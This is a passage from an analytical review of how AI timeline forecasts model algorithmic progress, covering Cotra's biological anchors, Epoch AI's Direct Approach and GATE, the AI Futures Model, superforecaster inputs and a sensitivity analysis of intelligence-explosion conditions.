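A smooth growth rate also hides rare, large steps. In 2020, the developers of the chess engine Stockfish added a small neural network to judge board positions, and its efficiency jumped by more than at any other time in the series. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps. But when they fitted it only to the seven years of detailed records from before 2020, they got a model in which progress was almost entirely gradual, with little sign of the coming jump. Even after they included the jump in the data,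 simulations from the model seldom produced another like it.

In language models, the move to reasoning before answering was probably a step of this kind. Epoch AI lists its gain as equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute, an estimate from Ho and Berg (2025). That equals about 25 months of ordinary progress at a rate of 3 times a year. The estimate applies to subjects where long reasoning helps most, so forecasters should not apply it to every kind of work.

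Whether to add such a step to a forecast depends on the period the trend covers. Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate excludes reasoning models, but Scher's includes them, so adding a tenfold gain for reasoning models to his rate would count that gain twice.

Future breakthroughs are much harder to allow for. Suppose, for illustration, that tenfold steps arrive at random, on average once every four years. Over four years there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. Outcomes could therefore differ by a factor of 100 even if the average frequency and everything else were the same. Better measurement of ordinary progress would not remove this uncertainty, and there are too few known cases to estimate the frequency precisely.

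An algorithmic idea may also be of little use until enough compute is available, as was probably true of reasoning training. Some future advances may require larger training runs, in which case slower growth in compute would delay them.

### How much further efficiency could rise

Producing a given capability must take some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows how much. Humans master many tasks with far less data than current models use. Forethought treats this as proof that much more data-efficient methods are possible, though it is unsure whether language models have become more data-efficient over time, or whether training from scratch will ever match people.

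Davidson and Houlden estimate a limit to efficiency gains, but they have little evidence for it. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them explains that the estimate came from asking various people how efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's, and by how much. The same author calls the estimate "especially speculative" and accepts that the range should be much wider.

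Algorithmic progress can slow or stop, as it has in other kinds of software, but those cases don't help predict when this would happen in AI. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms for many kinds of computing problem over several decades. For large problems, the algorithms for nearly half of the types had hardly become more efficient, while those for about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year. Erdil and colleagues report that between 1998 and 2018, the efficiency of programs for linear programming, a standard method of planning and allocation, had a doubling time of more than six years.

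A distant limit on algorithmic efficiency has little effect on a short forecast, but it matters sooner if the forecast assumes faster progress. If the best possible methods were 10,000 times as efficient as today's, efficiency would reach that limit in four years if it grew tenfold a year, and in a little over eight if it tripled each year. Diminishing returns would probably slow progress well before the limit was reached.

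## How forecasting models represent the uncertainty

The simplest way to model algorithmic progress is to assume a single rate, such as a threefold improvement per year. A probability distribution represents the uncertainty better, but the forecaster then has to decide whether one unknown rate holds for the whole forecast or the rate changes from year to year. Some forecasters also cap the total gain or add a separate chance of a breakthrough. Others calculate the rate from research effort instead of assuming it. Many models combine several of these approaches, and the choice among them can affect the forecast as much as the width of the distribution does.

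### One unknown rate or a new rate each year

Take Anson Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year. In orders of magnitude it runs from 0.30 to 1.70 a year, centred on 1. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on that scale, the middle 80% spans 2.56 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is:

σ = (1.70 − 0.30) / 2.56 ≈ 0.55 orders of magnitude a year

Suppose first that the true rate is constant but unknown. The forecaster runs the model thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation), and each run draws one rate and keeps it. A rate that is too high by 0.55 in the first year is too high by the same amount in every later year, so the errors add up:

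standard deviation after T years = T × σ

After five years this is 2.7 orders of magnitude. Now suppose that each year brings an independent draw from the same distribution. High years partly cancel low ones, and the spread grows only with the square root of time:

standard deviation after T years = √T × σ

If the rate of progress varies independently each year, the standard deviation of the total gain after five years is 1.2 orders of magnitude. The median gain is 100,000-fold whether the rate varies this way or stays constant, but the 80% interval runs from about 2,700-fold to 3.7 million-fold if the rate varies, and from 32-fold to about 312 million-fold if it is constant.

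Whether to draw the rate once per simulation or once per year depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Ho's interval mostly reflects ignorance about the current rate, because compute figures are missing and estimation methods give different results. That kind of error persists from year to year, so a single draw per simulation suits it better. Yearly draws suit real variation, such as the timing of discoveries. If each source contributed half the variance, the standard deviation after five years would be 2.1.

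Drawing a new rate of algorithmic progress too often can make a forecast look more certain than the forecaster's knowledge justifies. A forecaster who drew a new rate every month from Ho's interval would get a standard deviation of only 0.35 orders of magnitude after five years.

A forecaster should cut off the distribution of the yearly factor at 1, because developers can always go back to last year's methods. Without the cutoff, a normal curve fitted to Ho's interval gives about a 3% chance of a factor below 1, which would mean that methods get worse. With independent yearly draws, about one five-year simulation in six would contain such a year.

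### Breakthroughs and ceilings

A model can also include breakthroughs as occasional jumps on top of the ordinary rate of progress. If tenfold jumps arrive at random, once every four years on average, they contribute a standard deviation of about 1.1 orders of magnitude over five years. Variances add, so combining these jumps with an unknown constant rate raises the total standard deviation only from 2.7 to 2.9. With independent yearly rates, it rises from 1.2 to 1.7. Both results assume that the forecaster knows how often breakthroughs come.

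A multiplier cannot represent every breakthrough. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report distinguished steady progress from a breakthrough that would take training a transformative system (one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution) from impossible to feasible. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a change of paradigm would make her whole calculation irrelevant. Scott Alexander concludes in his review on Astral Codex Ten that no such change had happened by 2026. A forecaster who still expects one has to give it a separate probability, because no amount of compute spent on the old methods would have the same effect.

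Ceilings on the total gain can take effect gradually or almost all at once. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, a 2023 forecast of transformative AI, uses this formula:

capped gain = L × (1 − e^(−v/L))

Here v is the gain without a ceiling and L is the ceiling. The ceiling has almost no effect until v comes close to L. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's later economic model, the growth rate is instead proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left before the ceiling, so it has already halved by the halfway point on a log scale.

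If efficiency would otherwise grow tenfold a year and the ceiling is a 10,000-fold gain, the Direct Approach formula gives a gain of 99.5 after two years and about 6,300 after four. *GATE*'s formula gives about 37 and 340 because the ceiling slows growth from the start, whereas in the Direct Approach it has little effect until the gain gets close to it.

The height of the ceiling is mostly guesswork. For *GATE*, Epoch AI offers three rough arguments:

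- A theoretical minimum for an image classifier suggests that about ten orders of magnitude of improvement remain.
- The computation a human brain performs in 30 years is about twelve orders of magnitude below an earlier median estimate of the compute needed to train human-level AI.
- Efficiency has improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks another four are more likely than not.

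The permitted range runs from 50 to 100 million. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, instead allow 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of further gains after AI systems can take over AI research. They use a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal ratios within the range and none to values outside it. Such hard limits are a strong claim given how little evidence they have about the quantity.

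### Cotra's single path

Cotra first estimated how much compute a transformative system would need. She could not measure this directly, so she used several biological comparisons, including the computation done by a human brain and by all the brains in evolutionary history. She weighted each comparison, which produced a wide probability distribution for the requirement. She then projected how much effective compute developers would have in each future year, based on spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. The probability that developers could afford a transformative system by a given year was the share of the distribution below that year's projection. The median date fell in the 2050s.

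For algorithms, she relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. Two other figures gave some support. The running time of commercial programs for mixed integer problems, a type of planning problem, had halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. An older survey of six fields had found halving times of 13 to 36 months, according to a colleague who knew it.

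Cotra then lengthened the halving time, because researchers could optimise an image classifier directly against a clear benchmark but not a transformative system that did not yet exist. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. The yearly improvement of 30% that Alexander attributes to her corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months, twice that of her main source. She acknowledged that the adjustment left a lot of room for judgement and that some readers might prefer to shorten the halving time instead. She had spent less time on this input than on any of the model's other three main inputs.

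Cotra's model treated algorithmic progress as a fixed path and put most of the uncertainty into the compute requirement. She aimed for a spread of about five orders of magnitude in either direction, on top of the differences between the biological comparisons. In a later reply to a reader, she agreed that the proper technique would include uncertainty about algorithmic progress, and that this uncertainty would be quite wide. She counted this among the most important directions for further work.

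A wide distribution over the compute requirement cannot fully replace uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress. A 100-fold error in the requirement stays the same size however long the forecast runs, while an error in the rate starts small and grows every year.

### How far off the assumption was

Alexander's review uses figures from John Crox, who in 2025 compared an updated version of Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who made the update in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox's figure was 10.7-fold, with algorithms contributing a factor of 3.0 instead of 1.3. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's version, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

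Alexander claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the original forecast very close to current ones. A simple calculation supports him. He puts the distance from 2020 models to Cotra's target at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years to cover at the original forecast's growth rate of 3.6-fold a year. Correcting only the algorithmic rate cuts this to 13 years, and also correcting the growth of physical compute cuts it to 12.

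He blames the error mainly on Cotra's source, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. But Hernandez and Brown's figure was equivalent to 1.7 times a year, and Cotra lowered it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for almost a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.

The verdict depends on an estimate, because nobody has observed the true rate directly. The main intervals for language models exclude Cotra's assumed rate of 1.3, including the wide interval that Ho and colleagues got by pooling several formulas. But if Whitfill's correction for selection bias were right, the true rate could be about 1.1, and her assumption would have been slightly too high. The evidence that this input was wrong is stronger than the evidence that her date was off by twenty years, because transformative AI has not yet arrived and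 Alexander judges her date against newer forecasts.

The forecaster Marius Hobbhahn had criticised the model for treating algorithmic efficiency and hardware prices as fixed values instead of distributions that change over time. Alexander thinks distributions might have shown Cotra how much depended on these inputs and given more probability to early dates. They would have helped only if they were wide enough to include a yearly factor of 3. The halving times she cited, 13 to 36 months, correspond to yearly factors of about 1.3 to 1.9, so she would have needed to allow for language models improving much faster than the fields for which she had data.

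### One draw per simulation

In the Direct Approach model, Epoch AI used a scaling law to estimate the compute required for an AI model whose scientific writing a human judge could tell from an expert's only after reading a great deal of it. Epoch AI then simulated spending, hardware and algorithms until effective compute exceeded that requirement.

Each simulation draws three numbers for algorithms:

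- The base rate comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of computer vision. Its central value is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, or about 1.8 to 6 times a year.
- A transfer multiplier allows for progress towards transformative AI being faster or slower than progress in computer vision. Its distribution comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff and has a median of about 0.66, so most simulations reduce the base rate.
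- The ceiling, which also comes from the staff poll, has a median of about five orders of magnitude and an 80% interval of roughly two to twelve.

The simulation multiplies the first two numbers to get a rate of improvement, which it uses every year until the gain approaches the ceiling. Because this rate is constant but unknown, errors in it build up over time. The simulation draws spending separately, so if spending slows because it has reached its limit as a share of the world economy, algorithms keep improving at the same pace. In reality, having less money for research and experiments would probably slow them too.

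Epoch AI revised the base rate twice within a few months in 2023. The first interval, from another staff poll, was 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. The second, 0.21 to 0.65, drew on the computer vision study, and the current interval replaced it in October. The technical appendix still specifies the first interval. Opinion has since changed by much more than these revisions did. With the transfer multiplier included, the model's 80% interval runs from roughly 1.3 times a year to between 4 and 5 times, well below Ho's current best guess of 10. Unlike Cotra, Epoch AI put uncertainty on the rate, but the data still came from image classifiers, and the staff poll lowered the rate, as Cotra's adjustment had.

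### A rate that depends on research spending

In *GATE*, algorithmic efficiency grows according to the Jones model, with spending on software research as the input, and the ceiling then slows that growth. An imaginary planner decides how much the economy spends on research, chips, other capital and consumption. If AI becomes more valuable, the planner can spend more on research, and algorithms improve faster. *GATE* therefore avoids the Direct Approach's assumption that a slowdown in spending doesn't affect algorithmic progress.

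In a single run of *GATE*, the user sets the exponents, the productivity of research and the ceiling, and algorithmic progress involves no random draw. An optional feature makes the planner uncertain about the relationship between effective compute and the share of work that AI systems can do, but not about how fast algorithms will improve. The planner considers several possible relationships, which agree up to a point and then level off at different degrees of automation, and rules some of them out as training runs grow.

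Users can explore that question by rerunning the model with other settings, including preset combinations of low, median and high values. These presets are easy to misread because a run with every input at its 95th percentile does not give the 95th percentile of the outcome. If three inputs are independent, the chance that all of them exceed their 95th percentiles is 1 in 8,000.

Calculating the rate of algorithmic progress also shifts the uncertainty to quantities that are harder to check. *GATE*'s parameter table lists a default of 0.0625 for the exponent on research spending, but the accompanying explanation derives 0.14. The other exponent is 0.32 in both places. If research spending doubled every year and efficiency were still far below its ceiling, efficiency would eventually grow about 1.14-fold a year with the first value and 1.35-fold with the second, or about 2-fold and 4.6-fold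 over five years. The default ceiling also differs, at 10,000 in the table and 100,000 in the explanation.

Forecasters can combine a calculated rate of algorithmic progress with random draws of a model's inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, in which AI systems gradually take over research tasks, and reports the results of 10,000 random samples of its inputs.

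### Random inputs and a research feedback loop

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also combines the two. It estimates when AI systems will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. In the model, research effort depends on coding labour, compute for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The Jones model is used to calculate how much this effort raises software efficiency. More efficient software makes AI systems better at coding and research, and their work adds to the research effort.

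Each simulation draws a set of inputs and then calculates the path of algorithmic progress. The inputs include the recent growth rate of software efficiency and how quickly research taste improves with effective compute. Some inputs are extremely uncertain. The 90% interval for how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, for example, runs from 2 to about 200 times the present speed. The forecasters also correlate some inputs, so that when coding ability improves quickly in a simulation, research taste tends to as well. If they drew every input independently, favourable values would coincide less often and extreme outcomes would be rarer.

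Every simulation uses the same equations and assumes that better data arrives in proportion to better algorithms, so the spread of results does not reflect errors in the model's structure. For example, the group's previous model, published in April 2025, wrongly left out diminishing returns, and drawing more samples from it would not have revealed the omission. With median inputs, that model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicts December 2031. Revised input estimates account for only about one year of the five-year difference. About two years come from a smaller effect of AI systems on research before the superhuman coder arrives, partly because the new model corrects the omission and a bug. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about one year, and including compute for experiments adds another.

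The forecasters also adjust for such errors by hand. Eli Lifland moves his median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. He also moves the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo keeps the model's median but gives more probability to both very early and very late dates.

| Model | Algorithmic progress | Random inputs | Fixed inputs |
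|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | One projected path | Compute requirement | Rate of progress |
| Direct Approach | Constant rate up to a ceiling | Base rate, transfer multiplier, ceiling | Each simulation's rate, once drawn |
| *GATE* | Calculated from research spending | None for algorithms; optional for automation | Exponents, research productivity, ceiling |
| *AI Futures Model* | Calculated from labour, compute and research taste | Recent software growth and many other inputs | Equations; data in proportion to algorithms |

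### Intervals that rest on judgement

Many of the inputs these models randomly sample are based on opinion. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that it presented 40 pages of economic models and simulations without enough emphasis on how crude the estimates were. The commenter argued that crude estimates can be worth sharing, but only if readers keep their crudeness in mind. The author replied that the function and its inputs were simple, and asked why a complicated way of estimating them should be a problem.

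A complex model can hide where its numbers came from. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their ceiling involves a fair amount of guesswork. Once a simulation combines that ceiling with better-supported inputs, the final percentages look as precise as if every input had come from data. Wide intervals do not fully solve this problem. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long people alone, without more compute, would need to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to a system far better than the best humans at every mental task. The median is 95 years, with an 80% interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. That interval is hardly overconfident, but no data could show that its upper end should be a million years rather than ten thousand.

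Forecasters who rely on intuition argue that the evidence is too thin to forecast without it. The AI Futures Project adds that a model makes public the judgements a forecaster would otherwise make privately. Readers can see each guess, change it and rerun the model. Cotra's forecast supports this. Her single rate still depended on judgement, because she had doubled the halving time on judgement alone, and it left out only the range of other values she might reasonably have chosen. Because she described the adjustment openly, critics could find the weak input and later forecasters could replace it.

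The complaint is therefore a good reason to label each input by its source and report how the results change under other plausible choices, but not to go back to single values. A more demanding check is to rebuild the model in a different form, as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does for the *AI Futures Model*. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used far fewer inputs and drew them from its own prior distributions. It found the original conclusions fairly robust to simplification, which makes them less likely to depend on the more intricate equations. Both models still need an estimate of past algorithmic progress, though. METR names the measurement of that progress, and how effective compute relates to the share of real work that AI systems can automate, as the two main uncertainties.

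## How much the forecast depends on the algorithmic rate

A badly measured input has little effect on a forecast if other plausible values would give nearly the same result. Sensitivity analysis tests this. The simplest method is to change one input and rerun the model, but this can mislead when inputs influence each other, as spending and algorithmic progress probably do, so some models link them. When many inputs are uncertain, a forecaster can also calculate how much of the total uncertainty comes from each. Researchers have applied all of these methods to AI forecasts, and the algorithmic rate matters a great deal in some results and hardly at all in others.

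Over a long forecast, an error in the growth rate usually changes the result more than an error in the starting point. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. At that rate, AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon was twice as long, they would reach it one doubling, or 218 days, sooner. If the doubling time is really 131 days, METR's later figure for the period since 2023, they would reach it 1.9 years sooner.

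### Swapping one forecaster's inputs for another's

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk. Some questions resembled inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. One asked how much more efficiently developers could train an image classifier, compared with AlexNet, by the end of 2024 and of 2030. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left her compute requirement unchanged.

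| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time of the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Doubling time of spending on the largest training run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |

The median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs gave a median of about 2065, and their most conservative ones gave a median after 2100.

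The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, which on its own would have brought the date forward. Hadshar attributes most of the forty-year delay to compute prices and the growth of spending, with spending the largest single cause.

The comparison of algorithmic rates is not quite fair, because Cotra had slowed hers to allow for transformative AI being a harder target than image classification. Hadshar tried a similar adjustment, which lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 years to 2.72. The results hardly changed, even though efficiency would differ about 100,000-fold between the two rates if both held from 2025 to 2090. This may be because the model limits how far efficiency can rise, since even the slower rate could reach such a limit before 2090. Cotra did expect limited room for improvement, at least where her biological comparisons implied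 a low compute requirement.

The same forecasts have a different effect in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. For this comparison, Hadshar converted the tournament's 90% ranges into orders of magnitude a year. The superforecasters' range was 0.09 to 0.2, or about 1.2 to 1.6 times a year, and the experts' was 0.15 to 0.23, or about 1.4 to 1.7 times. Epoch AI's default at the time was an 80% interval of 0.21 to 0.65. Replacing the defaults for algorithms and spending with the superforecasters' inputs moved the median date from 2036 to 2065. Using the experts' inputs instead moved it to 2052.

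Growth in spending was again the largest cause, but the algorithmic rate came a close second. This is consistent with a rough calculation that compares the middles of the two ranges and applies the model's discount for progress that does not transfer from computer vision. In that calculation, the superforecasters' algorithmic input removes 0.15 to 0.2 orders of magnitude of growth a year, and their spending input removes about the same. The same forecast was fast compared with Cotra's but slow compared with Epoch AI's, so the importance of the algorithmic rate depended on which model the forecasters' numbers replaced.

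Later measurements mostly support the faster rates. Two months after the tournament closed, Erdil and Besiroglu published their estimate of a nine-month halving time for image classifiers, or 0.40 orders of magnitude a year. That is twice the top of the superforecasters' range, although the study's interval of 0.14 to 0.90 overlaps both groups' forecasts. Estimates for language models tend to be at least as high. However, the study measured past progress, while the tournament question covered 2024 to 2030.

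Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain over seven years is 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, the top of the experts' range, so even the optimistic end of that range assumed no acceleration. The participants' reasoning partly explains their low numbers. Some who gave low forecasts assumed that nobody would do further work on the problem, and one team pointed out that OpenAI's public leaderboard for training efficiency had received no new entries. The lack of entries is a sensible reason to expect little change in the leaderboard, but it is weak evidence that progress across AI will be slow.

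The participants were also too cautious about AI in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. Across all the resolved questions, individual participants did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that the largest run in 2023 had already cost $60 million. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was also $60 million.

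The 2090 date is also not the superforecasters' own forecast. In a survey after the tournament, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35% and the Direct Approach gives 53%. The survey defined transformative AI by a burst of economic growth, which is a stricter test than having enough compute to train it. But the gap is so large that the superforecasters must also have doubted other parts of the models, and changing the inputs does not measure the effect of those doubts.

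### Letting compute drive algorithms

In both of those models, algorithmic progress does not depend on spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is some function that relates the two to the horizon. Efficiency follows the Jones model of research, with compute for experiments as its only input. While that compute grows quickly, efficiency soon settles at a growth rate of λ/β (the returns to research) times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, and the horizon rises as a power γ of effective compute, then:

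growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Only the last term changes over time, so if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves as well. To make a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues need only the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. A higher estimate of the past rate of algorithmic progress would change their explanation of the trend but not their forecast.

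The power law was tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families because models within each family differ in compute but share nearly the same methods. A single slope of about 0.45 fitted both families well, which means doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. But the fit used only 30 data points, and the benefit of compute seemed to level off among the largest models.

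The slope also provides an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing the growth rate of the horizon by γ gives the growth rate of effective compute, and subtracting the growth rate of training compute leaves the contribution of algorithms. The result is about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. Unlike most estimates, it includes post-training and is based on tasks that resemble real work.

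Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, converts this estimate into a share in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Progress of 3.5 times a year is a logarithmic rate of 1.27, and training compute has grown by a factor of 4.5 a year:

1.27 / (1.27 + ln 4.5) ≈ 0.46

Algorithms therefore account for about 46% of the growth in time horizons, with a range of 31% to 71%. That share of the growth would continue after compute stopped growing only if algorithms improved independently of compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress would fade too, and the growth rate of the horizon would fall towards zero.

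In a milder slowdown, where compute growth halves, growth in time horizons falls by 27% if algorithmic progress is independent of compute, which accounts for 54% of that growth. It falls by 50% if algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, and by about 45% when Whitfill and colleagues add research staff as a second input. They seem to have given staff the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute, but correcting this would raise the 45% by only a few points.

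The forecast of a slowdown's effect uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported in the press. The projected compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them must come after compute growth slows.

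The delay depends heavily on the shape of F. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns to compute, for which the largest models provided tentative evidence, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The delay also depends on how fast horizons are growing before the slowdown. With METR's later doubling time of 131 days, the eight doublings from o1 to a one-month horizon would end in late 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth slows, and the delay at 50% reliability would largely disappear.

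METR expects a compute slowdown to have a milder effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that time horizons would grow somewhat more slowly, but that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. The main model of Whitfill and colleagues excludes this response because it assumes that only compute can improve algorithms. As they acknowledge, this assumption also rules out a software intelligence explosion.

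### Dividing up the variance

Tadepalli asks whether progress could accelerate without end if compute and human staff both stopped growing while AI systems did a rising share of the research. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, from efficiency, the research output they get from each unit of compute on those tasks. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, because efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks that still need people, and capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks.

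Each requirement reduces to a ratio that has to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_ν, g_R and g_h are the logarithmic growth rates of efficiency, research staff and the time horizon, and s is the 46% share from software. The elasticity σ measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less on another. The constant k describes how research work is spread across short and long tasks. At the baseline value of k, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. With baseline inputs, the efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold, and the capability returns are 3.45.

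In a simulation with 200,000 random draws of the six inputs, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli then calculated a Sobol index for each input, a measure of how much uncertainty about the outcome would disappear if a forecaster learned that input exactly:

index = 1 − (average variance left after learning the input / original variance)

The outcome is 1 if progress keeps accelerating and 0 if it does not. If progress keeps accelerating in a proportion p of draws, the variance is p(1 − p), or about 0.25 here. It would be zero if every draw had the same outcome.

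| Input | Baseline | Range | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Research staff growth, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Spread of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software share, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Time-horizon growth, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

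Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs. For example, efficiency growth of 0.9 passes the test if staff growth is 0.8 but fails if it is 1.0. If the other five inputs were known, 76% of the original uncertainty would remain, all of it from efficiency growth.

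Tadepalli also sorted the draws by efficiency growth. None of the draws in the slowest fifth led to lasting acceleration, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Both figures result largely from the assumed ranges. The slowest fifth covers gains of less than about 1.9 times a year, or a logarithmic rate of 0.66. Staff growth is never below 0.64, so almost no draw in that group can pass the efficiency test. The fastest fifth covers gains above about 3.6 times a year, and every draw there passes the test. The 15% that still don't lead to lasting acceleration fall short because capability grows too slowly.

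The choice between two published estimates of algorithmic progress would nearly determine the model's forecast. Anson Ho's best guess of 10 times a year would put the model well inside the fastest fifth, while the rate of about 1.1 times a year implied by Whitfill's correction for selection bias would put it in the slowest fifth.

Tadepalli's 49% is the share of draws from his input ranges that passed, and he denies that it is the probability of an intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to span the published evidence. He thinks the data are too noisy and too tied to past conditions to support a precise probability, even for someone who accepts the model. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which is the main constraint in the work of Whitfill and colleagues. It does not cover fully automated research or the possibility that AI systems become better than any human at choosing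 research directions.

The range for efficiency growth is itself open to question. Tadepalli pooled four estimates, given here as logarithmic rates:

- 1.17, from the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, with a weight of one half
- 0.99, from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of pretraining, with a weight of one sixth
- 0.92, from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of computer vision, with a weight of one sixth
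- 0.09, from the part of Gundlach and colleagues' measured gain that does not depend on scale, with a weight of one sixth

The weighted average is 0.92. For the spread, he averaged the uncertainty each source reports for its own estimate, which gives a standard deviation of 0.40 on a log scale. This leaves out the disagreement between the sources. With the same weights, the four central estimates alone have a standard deviation of about 0.9, mostly because of the lowest one. The pooled range of 0.42 to 2.02 excludes both that estimate and Ho's best guess, which is 2.3 on this scale. A wider range would probably give efficiency an even larger share of the uncertainty.

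The simulation also draws efficiency growth and the software share independently, although both depend on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grew at 0.09 a year, software could hardly account for 46% of the growth in time horizons. If the simulation linked the two draws, fast efficiency growth would coincide more often with fast capability growth, and a forecaster would learn more from knowing the algorithmic rate.

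Sobol indices cannot detect an error in the formula itself. The efficiency returns come from dividing one growth rate by another. For the chess program Stockfish, this shortcut gave nearly three times the fitted value. With a baseline of 1.07, a much smaller error would change the answer.

### Why the importance of the rate varies

The algorithmic rate dominates Tadepalli's result partly because of the question he asks. He holds compute fixed, so growth in spending, the largest influence on the tournament-based dates, cannot affect the outcome. He also asks whether progress passes a threshold, and baseline inputs put efficiency almost exactly at that threshold, so a small change in efficiency reverses the answer. Knowing how fast time horizons grow would remove almost no uncertainty about his result, because the capability test is usually passed comfortably, even though the same growth rate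 largely determines when AI systems will reach a one-month horizon.

The ranking is different in Davidson's takeoff model, which covers the same feedback between AI systems and AI research. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), its dominant inputs are how quickly AI systems can automate research tasks and how far that automation can go. The model estimates how long the transition takes, so the speed of automation affects every result.

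Growth in research investment matters in all of this work. Spending growth has the largest effect on the tournament-based dates, the whole forecast of Whitfill and colleagues depends on compute growth, and staff growth ranks second in Tadepalli's simulation.

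## The price of a fixed capability and the price of the newest models

Better training methods also make AI systems cheaper to run, but usually by a smaller factor. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses the rough rule that inference compute grows in proportion to a model's parameter count, while training compute grows with the square of that count. Under this rule, a model trained to the same ability with a tenth of the compute costs about a third as much to run, unless its developer also finds cheaper ways to run it.

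Companies rarely publish how much compute their models use to answer a question, so researchers study prices instead. Price is an imperfect proxy for efficiency because it also falls when chips get cheaper, when competition cuts profit margins, or when a company sells below cost to win customers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks in summer 2026. The prices alone don't show how much of that came from better algorithms.

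### Separating algorithms from chips and margins

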